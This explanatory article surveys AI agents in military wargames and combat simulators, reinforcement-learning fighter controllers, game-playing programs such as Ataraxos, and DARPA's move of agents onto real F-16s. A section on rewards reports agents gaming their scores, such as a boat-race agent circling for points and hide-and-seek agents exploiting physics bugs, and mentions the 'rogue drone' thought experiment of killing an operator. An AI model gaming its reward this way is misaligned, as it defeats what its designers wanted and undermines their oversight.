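# AI agents in military simulation and wargaming, autonomous weapons, and the influence of science fiction

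## Wargames, combat simulations and autonomous weapons: what the terms mean

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an imagined conflict and see the consequences. A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates movement, detection, hits and losses from rules or physics. Armed forces use both to train officers and test plans, and for several decades they have used software to control simulated vehicles and take the place of some players. Some of that software now learns its behaviour in simulation, and engineers have put a little of it into real aircraft. Novelists and film-makers have long told stories about machines at war, and people who argue about autonomous weapons often refer to those stories.

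### People deciding, models calculating

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition "in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". The players must also face friction, such as an active enemy, scarce supplies or missing information. If an automated system makes the decisions, the handbook calls the event computer-assisted analysis rather than a wargame.

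Definitions differ on the role of human players. An older NATO definition described simulating a military operation with specific rules, data and procedures. It didn't mention players, so the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) set it aside. The American analyst Peter Perla, in a 1990 definition quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, required "players representing the opposing sides". His 2007 revision requires only "a human player or players", and a commentary at opanalytics.ca points out that this allows one person to play against a computer in every other role. Most of these definitions therefore allow a machine to take part in a wargame, but there is dispute over whether games with no people count. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call it a "category error" to treat those as wargaming, because they produce data about software.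 Researchers use the word for games with and without people, so it is worth checking whether a particular game had human players.

A combat simulation estimates losses by calculating the results of many individual engagements. When one tank fires at another, the program checks whether a hill blocks the view, then looks up the chance that the crew spots the target at that range, the chance that a shot hits, and the chance that a hit destroys the target. With made-up figures, the chance of a kill might be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, removes the target if the number is below 0.2, advances the clock and turns to the next pair. Repeating this for every vehicle through a day of battle, and running that day a thousand times, gives an analyst a range of likely losses. Computer simulations such as Janus and OneSAF handle movement and visibility over digital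 terrain with little or no human help, according to opanalytics.ca.

A simulation's calculations don't involve people who might bluff or be short of sleep. Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* compares this to learning very little about soccer from a very good model of how a ball moves. A wargame can still use a simulation to work out results, but the UK Ministry of Defence warns readers not to mistake the simulation for the game.

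Military users also classify simulations by whether the people and equipment in them are real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment, as in a field exercise. In a virtual simulation, real people use simulated equipment, as in a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, both the people and the equipment are simulated. Constructive simulations are the type most often used to support wargames.

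Wargames are used for teaching and for analysis. In a teaching game, the players practice making decisions under pressure. An analytical game helps its sponsor find out, for example, whether two plans fit together or where a supply line would break. Most games do some of both, but in 1966 Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers to choose one as the main aim.

Wargames and simulations support different kinds of conclusions. Players choose differently each time, so no two wargames come out alike, and both handbooks caution that a wargame can show that something might happen but not how probable it is. A simulation is expensive to build but easy to repeat and vary. This explains much of the appeal of software players, which would in principle let an analyst repeat a wargame as easily as a calculation, though it is an open question whether the results would still tell us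 anything about human commanders.

### From Kriegsspiel to computer-generated forces

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when von Reisswitz and his son devised rules for a game called Kriegsspiel, German for "wargame". In 1824 the son, a lieutenant in the Prussian Guard, showed the game to General von Müffling, the chief of the General Staff, who recommended it to the whole army. Officers stood round a map and wrote their orders. An umpire moved the blocks representing troops, hid from each side what its troops could not see, and worked out losses using dice and tables.

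Adjudication means working out the results of the players' moves, and in the early game it was slow. Later Prussian officers therefore developed "free" Kriegsspiel, in which an experienced umpire used judgement instead of the rigid game's tables. Some users complained that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly", as three members of the US Army War College recount in the college's online journal, War Room. Both methods are still used. The tables became computer code, and some instructors now hand part of the umpire's role to language models. At the War College, faculty had a language model compare two student teams' plans and recommend an outcome, then reviewed its recommendation.

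Other armies took up the method after Prussia beat France in 1870–71. The best British example is a five-month game that Major General J. M. Grierson ran in 1905 on a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel with 42 ships in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The UK Ministry of Defence says the exercise led to reworked mobilisation plans and contributed to Germany's failure in the first campaign of 1914.

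That is a large claim to base on one game. The handbook also lists the Entente Cordiale among the results, although Britain and France signed that agreement in April 1904, the year before Grierson's officers played the game. The shipping figures are stronger evidence because they exposed a specific error that planners could fix. The other results are harder to attribute to the game, and the handbook's purpose was to bring wargaming back into favour.

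A firmer case is the Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which the Royal Navy ran from 1942 to 1945. Its staff played out attacks on convoys, with the escort commanders looking through a screen that limited their view to what a captain at sea would see. The games suggested, correctly, that German submarines were moving in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy. The unit then taught countermeasures to officers on their way to escort duty, so the same game served for both analysis and teaching.

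Military interest in wargaming fell after 1945, partly because operations research, the mathematical study of military problems, seemed so successful. Some of the most inventive gaming of the Cold War took place at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to advise the US Air Force. In the mid-1950s its social scientists ran political games in which teams of specialists played governments in a crisis and referees ruled on what they could do. In the 1980s, decades before today's chatbots, RAND built an automated version in which rule-following programs named Red Agent and Blue Agent could stand in for the Soviet and American teams.

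Over the same period, the US military linked vehicle simulators into networks, and the crews needed opponents. Programmers created computer-generated forces, which are simulated units controlled by software. Early versions were "semi-automated", meaning that one operator gave orders to a whole company of tanks while the program steered each tank by fixed rules, such as taking cover when under fire. Programmers wrote these rules by hand, and soldiers who fought these forces often enough could learn to predict their behavior.

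### Agents and autonomous weapons

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. A robot vacuum cleaner runs a simple agent that detects a wall and turns the wheels. In an air-combat simulation, an agent might observe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and choose how to move the stick and throttle.

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and error to obtain a high numerical reward. Think of a program learning a racing game with nothing but the lap time to go on. Its first attempts are random. After each lap the training procedure makes the steering choices that came before good times a little more likely, and over many thousands of laps the driving improves. The product is a controller, a trained rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does. (Machine-learning researchers call this a "policy".)

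A language model is an AI system trained on text, such as the one behind a chatbot that drafts a letter of complaint. In a wargame it can play a foreign minister, advise a player, or describe what a blockade did to a city. Its training material is quite different from the racing program's. A controller trained in a flight simulator is shaped by the simulator's physics, whereas a language model in a simulated crisis draws on what people have written about crises.

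An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The US military's directive uses a similar definition. An automatic door works in a similar way, since nobody decides who gets in once it is switched on. Some warships carry a gun that works like this against incoming missiles when the crew sets it to automatic. AFP noted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets for themselves.

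Governments did not agree on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system until September 2026, when a United Nations expert group adopted one by consensus. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group's chair called this a "working characterization" and stressed, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

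The chair also explained that if the people planning an attack identify a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they name only a class of object and the system determines which ones to strike, the system still fits the description. None of this is binding law yet. In November, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the agreement as well short of the ban that many of them wanted.

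### Three jobs for an agent

An AI agent can do three different jobs in a military simulation, and people who worry about "AI wargaming" do not always mean the same one.

One use of a simulator is to train an agent to control a real machine. The agent can crash ten thousand simulated jets while learning to fly, at little more than the cost of electricity, whereas no air force would accept losing that many real ones. Engineers then copy the trained controller onto the computer of a real aircraft or drone. This is the most direct path to autonomous warfare because the same controller operates the real machine, and it becomes part of a weapon as soon as someone connects it to the firing controls. The main obstacle is the simulation-to-reality gap, meaning any difference between the simulator and the real world that can make a trained controller fail in the real world.

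Another job for AI agents is to play the opponent. Pilots and staff officers need an enemy to practise against, and few people can convincingly play a foreign commander. The software can stay in the simulator, so it would lead to autonomous warfare only through what the human players learn from it. Officers who keep losing to a program, for example, may decide that they want one on their own side. This claim about persuasion is plausible, but it needs its own evidence. There is also a more direct route, because an agent that regularly beats good pilots is an obvious candidate to fly a real aircraft, where it would no longer be a training opponent.

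The remaining job is to help a staff compare plans. Military planners draw up several courses of action, or candidate plans, and think through how the enemy might answer each. Software can propose more of them, run each through a combat simulation and rank the results. The software need not control any weapon, since a commander can pick a plan from the ranking and soldiers can carry it out with ordinary guns. But if the software has compared four hundred plans and the staff has twenty minutes to review them, the officer who signs the order may be unable to explain why one bridge is on the target list and another is not. Human control is the degree to which a person understands, decides on and can stop a use of force, so in this case it has shrunk even though soldiers fire every shot.

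The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, does not keep planning and striking in separate boxes. Among the projects in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* is Agent Network, which is to develop agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

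Lawyers have begun to notice the same overlap. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, compares the UN text with earlier drafts, which required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have met that requirement, since the battery can fire without it. The UN text's phrase "operating together" is looser. Sari argues that, read literally, it could cover sensors and analytical software that merely might feed a targeting cycle that includes an autonomous weapon. States might then have to put such software through the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old, and Sari says it is not clear that states intended the wider result.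 Even the wide reading requires an autonomous weapon in the targeting cycle, so a planning tool that only gives lists to people with ordinary weapons would seem to fall outside it.

### What might pass from simulation to war, and from fiction to policy

Two questions run through this subject. One is what carries over from simulation to war, which could be a controller, a tactic, a ranking of plans, or a habit of trusting the machine. A controller is much easier to trace than a habit of trust, because engineers can test it in flight and compare the result with the simulator, while trust leaves few records. The US department clearly wants more of this transfer, since another of its projects is to speed up "feedback loops" that connect simulation with development and operations.

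That project is called Ender's Foundry, which raises the other question of what policy takes from fiction. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy called Ender believes he is fighting practice battles in a simulator, then learns that he was commanding a real fleet. The department's announcement does not explain the name. Panda and Reddie took their title from the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and they joke about the public's taste for "a little Skynet fear", a reference to the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films. These references show that officials and analysts know the stories, but showing that a story changed a policy would require identifying a decision that would have gone differently without it.

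## How software agents learn to fight inside a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by repeating a short cycle millions of times. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, and an update then changes the controller slightly. An agent with no prior training learns about combat only from this cycle, so it never learns about anything the simulator leaves out.

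### The training loop

BVR Sim, an open-source air-combat simulator released in August 2026, is a good example because its design is public. BVR stands for "beyond visual range", meaning fights in which aircraft fire guided missiles at opponents too far away to see. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes each part of the training loop. Tan works at China's Air Force Engineering University.

The agent receives a table of numbers as its observation every 0.4 seconds of simulated time. Each row describes one aircraft or missile with 40 numbers, including its position, speed, orientation and side. A duel needs three rows, and a fight between two pairs needs five.

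The agent chooses among 4,050 possible actions, each combining one of 15 changes of heading, one of 15 changes of altitude, one of 9 changes of speed, and a decision on whether to fire. One action can command a turn of up to 45 degrees, a climb or dive of up to 80 metres, and a speed change of up to 80 metres per second. A conventional autopilot moves the rudder and throttle. When the agent chooses to fire, the simulator selects an enemy that the radar is tracking and a missile that can reach it.

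The simulator calculates the reward as a weighted sum of terms for closing on the enemy, keeping a safe altitude, hitting the enemy with a missile, evading missiles, surviving and winning. Researchers set the weights and can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero.

For the update, most of the agents in this section use a method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or a close relative. It first estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the agent expected in that situation. It then adjusts the controller to increase the average of

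min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage ),

where the ratio is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. Suppose the controller fired in some situation 10% of the time, and firing went better than expected. The update raises that probability. With ε set at 0.2, however, the formula gives no further credit once the probability reaches 12%. The limit is there because the practice fights came from the old controller and are a poor guide to how a very different one would do.

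Learning all this takes a great deal of practice, so the simulator's speed matters. The faster version of BVR Sim simulates 104 seconds of a one-against-one fight per second of real time, or about 43 days of combat in ten hours. Adding realism usually slows a simulator, which leaves the agent with less practice. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game with simpler rules, played on a grid. Their simulator runs more than 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor, while BVR Sim runs about 260 decision steps per second on an ordinary processor.

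### Several agents and self-play

With more than one agent in the simulator, the result of each agent's action depends on what the others do. Researchers describe this situation as a Markov game. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, define it as

G = (N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, ρ, {Rⁱ}, γ).

N is the set of agents, and S is the set of possible states of the world, such as every combination of aircraft positions and speeds. Aⁱ is the set of actions open to agent i, and Rⁱ is that agent's reward. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and every agent's action, and ρ gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the actions taken in it.

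Each agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, Σ γᵗ Rⁱ, summed over time steps t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At 0.995, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same Swiss team, adds a set of observations for each agent, because a pilot never sees the whole state.

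Programmers can script the opponents that an agent trains against. BVR Sim, for example, includes enemies that fly straight, attack aggressively or keep their distance. But an agent that trains against a script only has to learn to beat that script. In self-play, the agent fights copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

In the grid game Generals.io, two players who can see only the area around their own territory gather armies and try to capture each other's base. Straka and colleagues used one network for both sides and gave it +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. At first the network learned almost nothing, because two players moving at random rarely find each other's base. So the team started with the bases 2 to 6 squares apart and widened the gap in stages to the distances of the real game. After seven days of training on four graphics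 processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat rock will play paper, its copy will learn scissors, and both will soon return to rock. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the science-fiction war game StarCraft II in 2019, dealt with this by training in a league that included agents whose only role was to find weaknesses in the main ones. An early version beat a professional five times in a row, but a later version lost a public match to the same player. Some months after that loss, Smithsonian Magazine reported that AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of online players. Straka and colleagues managed without a league in Generals.io, which suggests that careful tuning can sometimes replace one, though Generals.io is a much simpler game than StarCraft.

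The Swiss team, from the research institute IDSIA and the defence procurement agency armasuisse, trained its agents for close-range dogfights against a series of opponents. The agents first fought an aircraft that flew to random points, then one that chased them and fired, then a copy of themselves, and finally a random mixture of the controllers produced by self-play. The F-16 attack controller from the last stage won 64% of its duels against its predecessor, lost 15% and drew the rest.

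BVR Sim includes code for self-play, but Sun and Tan leave self-play experiments to future work. Their best-known result comes from fights against a single scripted opponent.

### One level picks tactics and another flies

An agent that had to discover tactics by moving the stick at random would spend most of its training crashing. Hierarchical control avoids this by splitting the job between an upper level that selects a tactic and a lower level that controls the aircraft to carry it out.

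In BVR Sim, the trained controller is the upper level, and it sends commands to the lower one, a conventional autopilot tuned to each type of aircraft. The same command therefore has the same effect in every aircraft. For example, a command to turn 20 degrees produces a 20-degree turn in both an F-15 and an F-22, although they respond differently to the stick.

Sun and Tan trained a controller only on the F-16 and then tested it, without further training, in four other aircraft. Each aircraft fought 960 duels. They repeated the test with the F-16's autopilot settings in every aircraft and also tested a set of hand-written rules.

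| Aircraft | Trained controller, matching autopilot | Trained controller, F-16 autopilot | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.8% | 53.1% | 31.9% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 3.8% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 11.4% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 8.8% |
| Average of the four new aircraft | 45.5% | 13.2% | 17.1% |

The figures are win rates. Sun and Tan don't say how many of the other duels were draws, so the 45.5% average isn't necessarily a losing record. The comparison across the columns is more informative. The same controller in the same F-22 won four duels in five with the right autopilot and none with the wrong one. Much of what "transferred" was therefore the engineers' knowledge of each aircraft, which they had built into the lower level by hand.

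The F-22 result probably also reflects the aircraft itself, not just tactical skill, since the controller did better in the F-22 than in the F-16 it had trained on, and the hand-written rules did best in the F-22 too. A controller trained on all five aircraft averaged 55.3% across them, against 47.0% for the one trained only on the F-16. Small differences are weak evidence, because only averages are available from this experiment and the opponent never changed.

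In the Swiss system, both levels learn. The lower level has three controllers for each type of aircraft. One attacks, one manoeuvres into position behind the enemy, which the team calls "engage", and one runs away. A "commander" above them observes the two nearest enemies and the nearest friendly aircraft, then chooses which of the three controllers should fly. It can choose again after at most 15 lower-level steps. Its reward counts only kills and losses, so it has to find its own tactics.

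Selmonaj and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated battles between groups of three aircraft and 1,000 between groups of ten. Teams with a commander won 90% of the smaller battles and 83% of the larger ones. A comparison agent with a single level, which controlled the aircraft directly, won none.

That zero is weaker evidence for hierarchy than it appears, because the single-level agent also trained without the graded series of opponents. The team chose not to test the two factors separately, so either one might account for the failure. The 83% came against enemy aircraft that used the same kinds of trained manoeuvres but picked among them at random, attacking 70% of the time. It therefore shows that the commander's choices between three manoeuvres were better than random ones.

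The team has since connected its agents to VR-Forces, a commercial simulator that defence organisations use for tactical training. The agents still train in the team's own simulator because VR-Forces does not yet support training them. Afterwards they join VR-Forces over a network, using a standard format for sharing every vehicle's position and movement between simulators. People in a purpose-built cockpit can then fly with or against the agents.

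The team's software can either calculate the agent's flight and send VR-Forces only the resulting position, or send the agent's control commands and let VR-Forces calculate the motion. In the second case the agent flies under physics it didn't train on, a mild version of the change it would face in a real aircraft. Selmonaj and colleagues describe the connection but give no results from fights against people. They say they want such agents to support people in life-critical situations, not to act autonomously.

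### What the agent learns depends on the model

Two simple models published by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester during the First World War show how much the simulator's assumptions matter. They describe how opposing forces wear each other down. Here, A and B are the sizes of the two forces, which have equal weapons.

In the first model every unit can see and aim at the enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

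dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA.

Dividing one equation by the other gives A dA = B dB, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the fight. This is the square law. If 100 units fight 80 until the smaller side is destroyed, √(100² − 80²) = 60 units survive.

If the larger force instead catches the enemy in two separate groups of 40, it has √(100² − 40²) ≈ 92 units left after the first fight and √(100² − 40² − 40²) ≈ 82 after the second. Dividing the enemy saves 22 units, although the total number of enemies and the quality of the weapons are the same.

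The second model covers fire into an area where nobody can see individual targets. Losses then depend on the number of shooters and also on how many targets are there to hit:

dA/dt = −kAB and dB/dt = −kAB.

Both sides now lose units at the same rate, so A − B stays constant, which is called the linear law. If 100 units fight 80 enemies at once, 20 survive. If they fight two groups of 40 in turn, 60 survive the first fight and 20 survive the second, so dividing the enemy gains nothing.

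Suppose an agent is trained in each model, with one point for every surviving unit. In the square-law simulator, the agent sometimes catches the enemy divided by accident and scores 82, where it usually scores 60. The training update makes the actions that led to the higher score more likely, and after enough fights the agent divides its enemies on purpose. In the linear-law simulator, catching the enemy divided scores 20, the same as everything else, so training doesn't reinforce it. If manoeuvring carries even a small penalty in time or fuel, training will remove it. Both agents have learned correctly, but they would give a commander opposite advice.

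Designers regularly make this kind of choice, often for convenience. In Generals.io, opposing armies cancel one for one, as under the linear law. Splitting the enemy therefore doesn't save an agent any units, though the agent may have other reasons to do it, such as slipping past to an undefended base.

The air-combat simulators contain similar choices. In one case, Sun and Tan changed only how a missile steers. Fired from 16 nautical miles, the missile reached its target in 28 seconds instead of 36, and at a higher speed. An agent that practised against the slower missile would learn that it could wait longer before turning away.

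In the Swiss simulator, a cannon has a range of 3.5 kilometres. An aircraft inside its narrow cone of fire has an 80% chance of being destroyed in each time step of a hundredth of a second, or 96% over two steps. Real fighter cannon are generally useful only within about a kilometre, and pilots have to hold their aim. A controller trained in this simulator could well have learned to take brief shots from long range that would miss in reality.

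### Rewards and errors that agents exploit

Training improves an agent's score, but the score its designers defined may not quite measure what they wanted. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, colliding with other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race but outscored human players.

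The rewards in the Swiss work suggest that a combat agent could similarly learn to collect points without attacking. The attack controller receives up to 0.05 points per step for a good position and between 1 and 10 points for a kill, with the most for a shot from directly behind. With the team's discount factor of 0.995, an agent that held the perfect position forever and never fired would collect a total of 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.995) = 10 points, the same as for the best possible kill. Each shot also subtracts 0.1 points. In practice fights end and enemies turn away, and the trained agents did shoot. But a position reward of 0.15 might have produced an aircraft that follows its enemy indefinitely.

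The same team avoided another loophole in the rewards. The controller that runs away receives a reward equal to the change in its distance from the enemy, divided by the size of the map, so flying two kilometres away and two kilometres back adds up to zero. If the designers had rewarded every increase without penalizing decreases, the agent could have collected points forever by flying in and out.

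Sun and Tan include a penalty for duplicate missile launches, presumably for a similar reason. An agent that is rewarded for hits and not penalized for misses has an incentive to fire all its missiles at once. Their software can also display each part of the reward separately, which would help a researcher notice when an agent's rising score came mostly from, say, altitude.

A reward that counts only wins and losses is much harder to game, but it doesn't protect against errors in the simulator, because a win that exploits a bug still counts. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiments, agents learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over walls, which the designers hadn't known the physics would allow. Trial-and-error search is very good at finding such errors because an agent tries actions that no sensible person would and keeps the ones that increase its reward.

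Both OpenAI examples come from games, and neither air-combat team reports a comparable incident. The most famous military example, the 2023 "rogue drone" that supposedly killed its operator for points, was a thought experiment. But the mechanism is the same in any simulator, so combat agents are probably vulnerable to it too.

Designers can look for errors in a simulator by comparing it with what it imitates. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real matches through their copy of Generals.io, and every square matched the original on every turn. BVR Sim can't be tested this way on that scale, because nobody has 10,000 recorded missile fights to replay through it. Its developers say its radar and missile data are simplified, its weather and electronic warfare are incomplete, and they didn't design it as a model for military operations.

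### Search and game theory

The agents described so far learn before the fight. During it, the controller just turns each observation into an action. A program that uses search also looks ahead while it plays, testing possible moves in a simulator before choosing one, as chess programs have done for decades.

Search is harder when players hide information from each other. In Stratego, a board game with a military theme, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Advancing a weak piece is a good bluff only if you sometimes advance strong ones too. The value of a move therefore depends on what you would have done with different pieces, so a program can't calculate it from the board alone.

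Game theory offers a target called a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't be beaten on average, whatever the opponent does.

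Google DeepMind (2022) used self-play to train an agent called DeepNash to approach an equilibrium in Stratego. DeepNash reached the top three on a large Stratego website, and the company described the game as "mastered". But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the best human players were still stronger. Their own program, Ataraxos, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

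Ataraxos combines self-play with search. Before each move, a network trained on its practice games generates many plausible versions of the board, each with a different guess at the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays each candidate move forward on these boards and averages the results. It then makes one more training-style update, for this decision only, and picks its move at random from the improved probabilities, which keeps its bluffs unpredictable. This takes a little over a second.

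The program needed 163 million practice games, about a thirtieth of what DeepNash used, and its main training run used roughly one five-hundredth as much computing. Zewe (2026) reported the result for MIT in September in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* and suggested that such a system could someday help people make strategic decisions when some information is hidden.

Ataraxos guesses at hidden pieces by assuming that its opponent plays the way it does, because it learned only by playing itself. That assumption would matter in a real conflict. It did little harm against Niemeijer, who won only once despite having three weeks to look for a weakness and knowing that the program wouldn't adapt to him. But both players followed the same short list of rules, and the program had an exact copy of them. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can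 build a "fast, accurate" simulator, which is possible for Stratego but not for most wars.

In games with more than two sides, players can form alliances, and an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees safety. Meta's Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and often betray each other. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose the moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero did well against people online. It is now mostly of historical interest, but when a military product advertises a language model, it is still useful to remember that Cicero's strategy came from the planner.

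The US Marine Corps will soon test this family of methods in a more detailed wargame. In *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, Harper (2026) reported that Marine Corps University had invited service members, government civilians and defence contractors to play against software from the company Strategy Robot. The company's founder, Tuomas Sandholm, helped create Libratus, the poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017. The scenarios involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

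The games run on Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame that calculates modern air and naval combat. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory has used it since January 2020, according to Marine Corps Gazette's *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition* (2021). The laboratory wanted numerical data to help decide what forces to build. One project the software supported was called Ender's Shadow, the title of another Orson Scott Card novel.

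According to the Marine Corps announcement, the opponent is "not a scripted computer opponent" and uses "computational game-theory techniques" to produce courses of action, evaluate them and adapt them as the game unfolds. That sounds more like search than a fixed controller, but the description is too general to tell how much the program learned beforehand and how much it works out during play. Either way, Command's model of sensors and missiles determines who wins, so a tactic that beats the marines in the game may not work as well outside it.

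In the Mindgame tournament, the program commands a whole side, and people get a language model to help them review their play afterwards. This gives the program more independence than some suppliers to the Marines were offering a few years ago. NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023) described an earlier game-solving system in which a person still set the initial strategy. One of the people behind that system said, "We know we want humans giving commands." The Marine Corps scheduled the tournament for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there should be enough games by spring to see whether experienced players find weaknesses in the program that did not show up in its own practice.

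## From the simulator to real aircraft and drones

The best-documented attempt to move controllers from simulated combat into real aircraft began with a public contest in the United States in 2020 and had reached ordinary F-16 fighters by the summer of 2026. These controllers fly real jets against real opponents, but there are no published reports of one firing a live weapon.

### A contest between simulated F-16s

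The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether a program could learn close-range air combat. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). APL also supplied practice opponents, the simplest of which, called Zombie, flew straight and level, while the best had learned by self-play. Eight teams, ranging from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, developed their agents in less than a year (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020).

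The simulated F-16s had no bullets. An agent did damage whenever its nose pointed within one degree of the opponent at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet, at a rate of

(3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500 per second,

where d is the distance in feet. Damage therefore built up twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, add that the simulator gave each agent its opponent's position, speed and orientation with no sensor error. The agents could act on this 50 times per simulated second. A pilot in a real dogfight has to keep the enemy in sight, often by looking back over one shoulder while turning hard.

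Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Its agent then beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0. Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won mostly by shooting accurately as the two aircraft flew towards each other. Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, so pilots get little practice at them. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also entered a team, points out that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality.

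So the score shows that a program can outshoot a person in a headset when it has exact data on the target's position, which is a narrower ability than the headline result suggests. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, called the contest a "limited environment" and told Fortune (2020), "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone."

Lockheed Martin's team had a small version of the transfer problem within simulation. When they moved a trained controller to a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about a millionth, far less than a real aircraft differs from its model. Over thousands of steps these differences grew until the agent lost some fights on one processor that it had won on the other. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

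### From the contest to the X-62A

AlphaDogfight was preparation for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). In ACE, an agent would handle the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle, which would work only if pilots trusted the agent. To measure trust, researchers had test pilots ride in the back of a jet trainer fitted with sensors that monitored their bodies, while another pilot in the cockpit pretended to be the AI. In 2021, Johns Hopkins APL added missiles, safety rules and fights between teams to the simulator.

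DARPA had planned to test the agents on small-scale aircraft first, but it went straight to a full-size jet and saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, agents from four developers (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI) flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the contest winner, the year before. People and methods carried over from the contest to the test aircraft, but the developers trained their agents for new conditions and under new limits.

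The opponents and weapons on those first flights were simulated. A second Air Force programme tested agents for long-range combat on the same jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that engineers could swap one programme's software for the other's in minutes. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the team had no major problems but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

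The X-62A first fought a crewed F-16 in 2023. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the fullest account of the preparation. The company's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. The company expected an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it started with an advantage, and to be killed in fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. Engineers then ran the software on real aircraft hardware before flying with it.

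Developers added structural limits before the live flights because the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane", as Hefron put it to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The test rules included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft. During early flights, pilots complained that the agent approached too fast for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and Shield AI says that precision and safety improved as soon as its engineers built the rule into training.

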